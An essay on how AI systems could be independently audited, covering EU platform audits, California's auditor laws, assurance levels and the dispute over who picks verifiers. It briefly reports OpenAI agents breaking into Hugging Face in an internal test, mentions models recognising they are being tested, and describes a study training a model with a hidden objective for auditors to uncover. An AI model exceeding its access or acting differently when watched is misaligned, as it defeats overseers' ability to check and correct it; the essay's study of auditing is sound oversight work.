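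The White House accord has moved faster than the standards authority. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. The signatories may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check against, and each company will apparently write its own standards.

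## First applications: accounting-style assurance for AI and online platforms

Auditors of Europe's largest online platforms have had to start work without detailed standards to check against. The EU's Digital Services Act requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, some of which concern the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The first reports, published in late 2024, are the nearest thing so far to a large trial of accounting-style assurance on AI systems.

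### The standard behind the platform audits

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) says the European Commission modelled its method for these audits on ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's existing international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on evidence, about someone else's claim. Shea Brown runs BABL AI, an algorithm-auditing firm that lobbied the Commission to take this approach, so he has an interest in calling it a success.

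ISAE 3000 separates five roles. Suppose an employer wants proof that a program for sorting job applications treats men and women alike. The program's maker is the responsible party, and the employer that orders the audit is the engaging party. If a testing firm does the measuring, it is the measurer or evaluator. The auditor who gives the conclusion is the practitioner, and the people who rely on that conclusion, such as the employer and a regulator, are the intended users. One organisation can fill several roles, but the practitioner has to be independent of the responsible party. In the platform audits, the platform is both the responsible party and the engaging party, because it picks and pays its auditor.

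The practitioner also needs suitable criteria, which ISAE 3000 defines as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The program is fair" fails this test because two practitioners could mean different things by it. American hiring guidelines give a more precise rule of thumb, that the less successful group should be selected at least four-fifths as often as the other. If the program selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio is 90% and the program passes. When a recognised body has issued the criteria, as FASB has with GAAP, the practitioner can presume that they are suitable. Otherwise the practitioner has to develop criteria for that engagement and justify them. Brown writes that most AI audits are still in this position.

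A practitioner can offer two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the platform complied". Limited assurance takes less work and ends in a weaker statement, that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest the platform did not comply. The Commission chose reasonable assurance, the level investors get from an audit of a company's annual accounts. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

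### What the platform audits could and could not check

Brown thinks the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks and followed its own policies. They had much more trouble assessing how the algorithms behaved. Criteria for that were largely missing, so each firm developed its own from the wording of the law.

The Act's wording supports him on the missing criteria. Article 38 requires a platform to offer at least one version of its recommendation system that does not rely on profiling users. An auditor can switch to that version, inspect the code and see whether a user's history still affects the feed. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to users' mental well-being, but does not specify how much harm would make a measure ineffective or how to separate the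 platform's effect from other influences in a person's life. The Commission's 2023 regulation on the audits allows auditors to test algorithms but leaves them to state their own criteria.

The Commission has since narrowed the gap a little. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend, for example, that platforms make children's accounts private by default and turn off autoplay. An auditor can check either setting in minutes. But a platform could follow both recommendations and still harm the children who use it.

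Brown's other claim, that the assurance framework itself worked, has less support. His evidence is that the engagements had a coherent structure and that practitioners understood the reporting rules. This suggests that accountants can do the work, but not that the platforms became safer. If he is right, though, the board that Manheim and colleagues want to write rules for AI auditors would repeat much of what ISAE 3000 already contains, and a board like FASB would be needed more.

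Brown also accepts that accountants' methods need adapting to systems that behave differently each time. An invoice shows the same figure every time an auditor checks it, but a model may answer the same question safely once and dangerously the next time. He asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample, which statistics can partly answer. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test conversations will contain none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer. That number is enough only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not detect that it is being tested.

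The auditor must then decide whether the remaining rate is material. With a million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 dangerous answers daily. That might be tolerable if the answers are bad recipes, but not if they help people make weapons. No established standard sets this limit.

### Attempts to write the missing criteria

O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project set out in 2024 to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", an AI version of GAAP. The project's post *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) admits that the team "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. One small team's first year is weak evidence that nobody can write the principles. The work was probably hard because AI developers have had only a few years to develop practices that a board could standardise, whereas businesses had kept accounts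 for centuries before GAAP.

The project then turned to records that technology companies already keep. Developers use logs and dashboards to run their services, and these show things like when a system failed and how it responded. Suppose a developer promises to block requests for help with weapons. Its logs might show that the filter was off for six hours and that 4,000 requests went through unchecked. An auditor could establish this without having to assess how dangerous the model is. But the developer decides what to log, and even an accurate log of a request may not record that the answer was dangerous, because nobody noticed.

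The project also became interested in protocols, the shared rules by which programs exchange messages. One of these, the Model Context Protocol, lets AI models use outside tools and data. When a model uses another company's tool, both companies can record the exchange, so an auditor can compare two records instead of relying on one company's internal logs. This would reveal some false entries, but it would not help with what a model does entirely inside its developer's own systems, where much of the most worrying testing takes place.

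A more modest approach is to standardise the information an evaluation report contains about the evaluation itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report's coverage of a subject as 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

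| Subject | Average score | Reports with any information |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 | 18 of 20 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 20 of 20 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 20 of 20 |
| Who they were | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |
| Their access, computing power and time | 0.35 | 7 of 20 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |

Reports were weakest on the facts a reader needs to judge whether the evaluators were independent. Only three scored above zero for selection and pay, and they mostly described the people hired to provide human comparison scores rather than the evaluation team. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training or a new tool. Scores also varied a lot within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 overall.

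The scores measure only how much a report discloses. An evaluator who explains that nobody reviewed the work gets full marks for disclosing it, even though the lack of review is a fault. The survey also ended in early 2025, so it doesn't cover more recent system cards. Still, a standard-setter could close the disclosure gaps quickly. It could require every report to state who paid the evaluators, how long they had and what access they got, without needing agreement on how to measure danger.

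Existing rules had not closed the gaps. Of the 21 laws, policies and other governance documents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight called for disclosure of matters such as selection and pay, and only two called for disclosure of access and resources. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers lacked the time and technical knowledge to read evaluation reports closely, so the main readers were other evaluators. This is another reason to write the full report for specialists.

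### What the new American rules ask auditors to check

American lawmakers have moved faster on who may audit AI than on what auditors should check it against. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes, but it does not require an audit. The law forbids developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, so the state can hold them to frameworks they wrote themselves.

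SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary title, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. A state agency will set the criteria for choosing among them, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state will therefore evaluate the measures auditors propose rather than supply its own.

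An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety, according to a California Assembly analysis. The commission would have been the closest thing in American law to a FASB for AI, but the enacted text leaves it out. It also leaves out a March 2025 provision, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that would have protected developers of certified models from lawsuits over harm.

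From 2029, the other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not assess their own earlier work, must keep their records for ten years, and must state in each report whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. These rules resemble the PCAOB's regulation of financial auditors. The governor has moved some of the deadlines earlier, and the registry is due to open in 2027.

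| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor checks against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | No auditor; the state can hold a developer to its own framework |
| SB 813 (California) | No | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | State law and the developer's internal standards |
| White House accord | Promised, not legally binding | Internal standards that each company apparently writes |

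California has made audits compulsory in one narrower field, companion chatbots. SB 1119, signed a day later, requires their operators to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Audits of the frontier developers themselves start in 2028 in Illinois, under SB 315. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

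SB 813 does give developers a reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this as a hint that courts may be more lenient toward audited developers. The law's sentence does not mention what the audit found. Unless courts also look closely at the findings, a developer could benefit from a narrow audit almost as much as from a thorough one.

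Most of these measures would have auditors check whether a developer kept its own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the promises, if kept, would keep the risk acceptably low.

A compliance review is feasible now because an auditor can break a vague promise into controls. Suppose a framework states that the developer "will assess each model for biological risk before release". The auditor could ask for a test plan dated before the tests began, evidence that the tested version was the one customers later received, and an executive's signature dated before the release. These checks rely on documents and dates, like the procedural questions that accounting firms handled well in the platform audits. Homewood and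 colleagues suggest that a developer could begin with a Big Four accounting firm and later add a specialist evaluator. They expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming.

The developer could pass all of these checks with a test too easy to reveal the danger, or with a risk threshold set too high. If it failed, it could rewrite the framework before the next review. WorldCom could not rewrite its rule on line costs, because the rule came from GAAP. A compliance review is still worth having while no better criteria exist, since a developer that breaks its own promises is unlikely to keep stricter ones. But the auditor's report should state plainly that the auditor did not judge whether the promises were good enough.

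California may go further. The governor asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside developers' offices to check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Those verifiers would learn much more about what happens inside the company, but they would still need a standard to compare it with.

### Four levels of assurance

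The conclusions an auditor can justify also depend on how much the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week test from a multi-year inspection.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss | When feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions put to the model from outside, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
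| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, training logs and staff | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

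After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor largely takes the company's word for everything outside its own tests. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's tests, which can expose sloppy work or cherry-picked results, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

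They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because both must work even when the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. An AAL-3 auditor would need to know about every large training run, including undeclared ones. That requires something like the chip-hour ledger, with records that the developer cannot alter unnoticed. AAL-4 would add checks on the chips themselves, up to destroying samples to look for tampering. Auditors would also need to examine valuable models without being able to steal them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

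Money is a smaller obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about eight minutes of revenue. The dates in the table are less certain, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Fortune (2026) reports that Brundage founded his institute to campaign for outside audits, so he has some reason to be optimistic about when they will be ready.

The lower levels provide less assurance than a financial audit. American auditors must plan their work to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether through error or fraud, though they sometimes fail, as at WorldCom. Auditors working at AAL-1 or AAL-2, by contrast, mostly look for mistakes. People who hear that a model has "passed an independent audit" may assume the stronger assurance, so a standard should require developers to state the level wherever they cite the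 audit.

An audit can also describe a model accurately and still mislead readers about the company. Developers run many versions at once, including internal ones with more freedom than the public product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. An AAL-1 audit of the company's public chatbot could have been accurate in every detail and given no warning of this. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole organisation, as financial auditors do when they include all of a group's subsidiaries.

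### The dispute over competing verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, wants private organisations to compete for this work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government decides what outcomes AI systems must meet and licenses expert organisations to check that they do. Developers choose whether to take part, and those that do gain a trusted label and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that private experts know the technology better than legislators and that competition would push them to improve their tests as models change.

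Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for outside verification partly on the grounds that the public knew of the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. This slightly overstates the point, because Hugging Face had reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But Hugging Face could report the attack only because it was the victim. If a model had misbehaved without affecting anyone outside the company, no outsider would have had a reason to investigate.

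Scholl accepts the need for scrutiny but thinks competition would ruin it. The credit rating agencies that approved bad loan packages before 2008 also had government approval, but this did not make them strict. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

The same arithmetic could apply to an AI verifier. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $1 million a year and will leave if the verifier fails its new model. If the verifier passes the model, it faces a 2% chance each year that a disaster will expose the model's fault and the verifier will lose its licence, worth $20 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, so the verifier makes more money by passing the model. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but it lets the developer choose and pay the verifier. The developer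 can still pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year.

Scholl adds that customers may not push for strict verifiers either. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they could be hurt in a fire. A company buying an AI model may prefer a lenient verifier if that means more features, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Verifiers would then compete to be quick and cheap while meeting the minimum the government set.

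The Institute for Law & AI also objects to developers choosing and paying their verifiers, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money, but only up to the policy limit, so insurance would address catastrophes less well than common harms.

The best reply to Scholl is to keep private verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this could matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. For some plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random,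 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Later it also paid them more for accurate work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment contributed. It also depended on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney again. An overseer of AI auditors could similarly count transcripts again or rerun a test of coding ability, but it would learn less from repeating a test for deception if the model recognised that it was being tested both times.

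Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. But verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. The regulator could give each verifier a model with a fault it has planted and assign more work to those that find it. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, did not. Such contests would reward skill at finding the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, which may differ from the faults that matter most. They would still be a better basis for choosing a verifier than the developer's preference.

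Brundage and colleagues would go part of the way in this direction. They want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and an overseer like the PCAOB. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. An overseer with these powers would answer much of Scholl's objection if it punished bad audits before a disaster exposed them.

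To do that, the overseer would need a way to recognise a bad audit. Under Fathom's model, the government sets the outcomes that verifiers must secure. If the required outcome is a very low chance of catastrophe, a careful verifier and a careless one could both go years without a catastrophe, so their records would look the same. Brown reports that Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible, and that one of the first things the commission must consider is whether measurable metrics for risk exist.
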